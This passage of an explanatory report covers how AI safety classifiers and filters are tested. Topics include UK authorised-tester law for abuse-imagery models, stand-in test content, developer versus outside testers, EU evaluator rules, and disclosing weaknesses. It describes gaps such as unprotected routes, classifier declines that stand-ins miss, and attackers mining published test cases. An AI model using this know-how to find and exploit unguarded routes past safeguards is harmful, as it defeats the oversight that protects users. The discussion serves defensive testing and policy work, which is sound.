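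The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that technology companies and child safety charities could become "authorised testers" and check models before release. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reported that the government planned an expert group to prevent illegal material from leaking and to support researchers, who could find the work distressing.

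The proposal is now law, but the law doesn't protect testers on its own. Since June 29, 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) has let the Secretary of State create defences through regulations, but both Houses of Parliament must first approve a draft. A tester then needs an authorisation from the Secretary of State, who can attach conditions to it and later suspend or withdraw it.

According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the power could also let approved organisations possess models built to generate child abuse images, and they could then study what these models can do. Possessing such a model is otherwise a new offence, punishable by up to five years in prison.

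The wording covers testing whether technology can create prohibited material or help to create it, which seems to include sending requests through an image generator with its safety layer on. Whether it covers running a collection of illegal images through a copy of the classifier is less clear, because the classifier doesn't create anything. The regulations could settle this, and Hanson's concern about failed safeguards is a good reason to include classifier tests.

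An operator without authorisation can still use an agreed harmless image, but only to check that the layer is connected and blocks what it detects.

### Harmless stand-ins for weapons content

Testers have more freedom with text about weapons, but few companies would want their staff to keep a large collection of accurate instructions. Testers can instead use a stand-in, which is a harmless text that replaces the dangerous one. For example, a developer could add an imaginary animal to the list of restricted content, and testers could then ask questions about it.

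Asking about the animal in several languages and phrasings would test whether the classifier recognises a subject in unfamiliar wording, which a fixed string can't test. But it wouldn't test whether the classifier can tell a dangerous biology question from a student's homework, which is harder. A later version could get worse at making that distinction while still blocking every question about the animal.

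Testers of airport scanners have better stand-ins for dangerous material than testers of text classifiers do. They can use inert materials with a density similar to an explosive's, and an X-ray scanner responds to these much as it would to an explosive because it partly measures density. A text classifier has to respond to meaning, and a text with the same meaning as instructions for a weapon would be just as dangerous.

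Testers can also take a dangerous text and remove the steps that make it useful, but the test result is then hard to interpret. If the classifier blocks the text, it may be reacting to the vocabulary that remains. If the classifier allows it, that may be correct, because the text is no longer harmful.

Operators can partly solve this problem by keeping a small set of real cases in a closed facility, where a few vetted specialists run them on each new version. They can then use stand-ins for daily tests on the live path. If the block rate on real cases falls from 95% to 85% between versions while the rate on stand-ins stays at 99%, the operator knows the stand-ins can't detect that kind of decline.

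### Developers or outsiders as testers

A developer's own engineers know the system's access points, routes and recent changes, and they can run a test within minutes of a change. But their employer may lose money if a failed test delays a release, and the engineers may share the assumptions that caused the fault. Outsiders have less reason to overlook a failure, though this advantage shrinks if they depend on the developer for their next contract.

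Outsiders can test only the routes they know about and can access. To send a test case through Anthropic's contractor platforms, for example, they would have needed to know that the platforms existed and have an account there. The developer could sensibly supply a complete list of routes and let outsiders choose the cases, the times and the routes. If outsiders picked five of 20 routes at random every three months, they would have a 32% chance of missing a particular unprotected route for a whole year. They should therefore send at least one simple case along every route and choose routes at random only for longer tests.

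*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes licensed bodies of experts for this work. They would review evidence and conduct or supervise authorised tests within a defined boundary. A finding would not automatically apply to another workflow, customer base or deployment setting. Under that rule, a good result on a public chatbot could not have served as evidence about the contractor platforms. The paper also recommends continuing verification after deployment, because one-time checks become outdated as systems change. It would require outside verification only where the risks of a particular use justify it.

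The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* already requires companies that sign it to have independent external evaluators test their models. Companies can claim an exemption if they show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if they can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The code is voluntary, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

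The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists filtering and continuous monitoring among the safeguards companies must build in, and adversarial testing among the ways to analyse risks. This is a good basis for testing safety layers, but an evaluation of a model doesn't necessarily cover every route by which users can reach it. The "similarly safe" exemption is a particular weakness because it relies partly on comparable benchmark results, and two models with identical results can differ in whether their classifiers are connected.

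The UK's AI Security Institute gets early access to models for testing before release under a voluntary arrangement with companies, according to ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns* (August 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would consider making such tests compulsory if necessary. Voluntary access can work well while companies and the institute are on good terms, but a company with something to hide has the most reason to refuse.

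### Publishing results without helping attackers

Customers and regulators can't judge a safety layer if its test results stay secret, but a detailed report of its failures could help an attacker. The same dispute has come up over US government tests of AI models' cyber abilities. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that officials don't plan to publish the details of their testing framework. Critics point out that governments don't use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars. The article's author replies that the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe, and that governments would want to keep information about offensive cyber abilities private anyway.

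Publishing a car's crash test doesn't make the test less useful, but publishing the test cases for a safety classifier or monitor can. The cases can end up in training data, or attackers can use them to see which requests the testers never tried. But the number of cases, how testers chose them, the routes they covered, the date and the overall miss rate would give an attacker little practical help, and outsiders need these facts to judge how much evidence a clean result provides.

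Secrecy also protects less than operators may hope. Uber's guardrail still blocked most of the strongest model's attacks even when that model had the exact list of permitted requests. A classifier that depends on secrecy could fail as soon as one employee reveals how it works.

AI operators can adopt software companies' established practice for disclosing specific weaknesses. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately, the company gets a fixed period to repair it, often 90 days, and then the details become public. Anthropic disclosed the gap on its contractor platforms about four months after closing it, when the information could no longer help anyone exploit the gap. Some weaknesses in a learned classifier may take longer than 90 days to fix, or may return after retraining. In those cases, the operator can publish the kind of failure, how long it lasted and how many exchanges it affected,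 and share the requests that caused it only with outside testers who need to check the repair.
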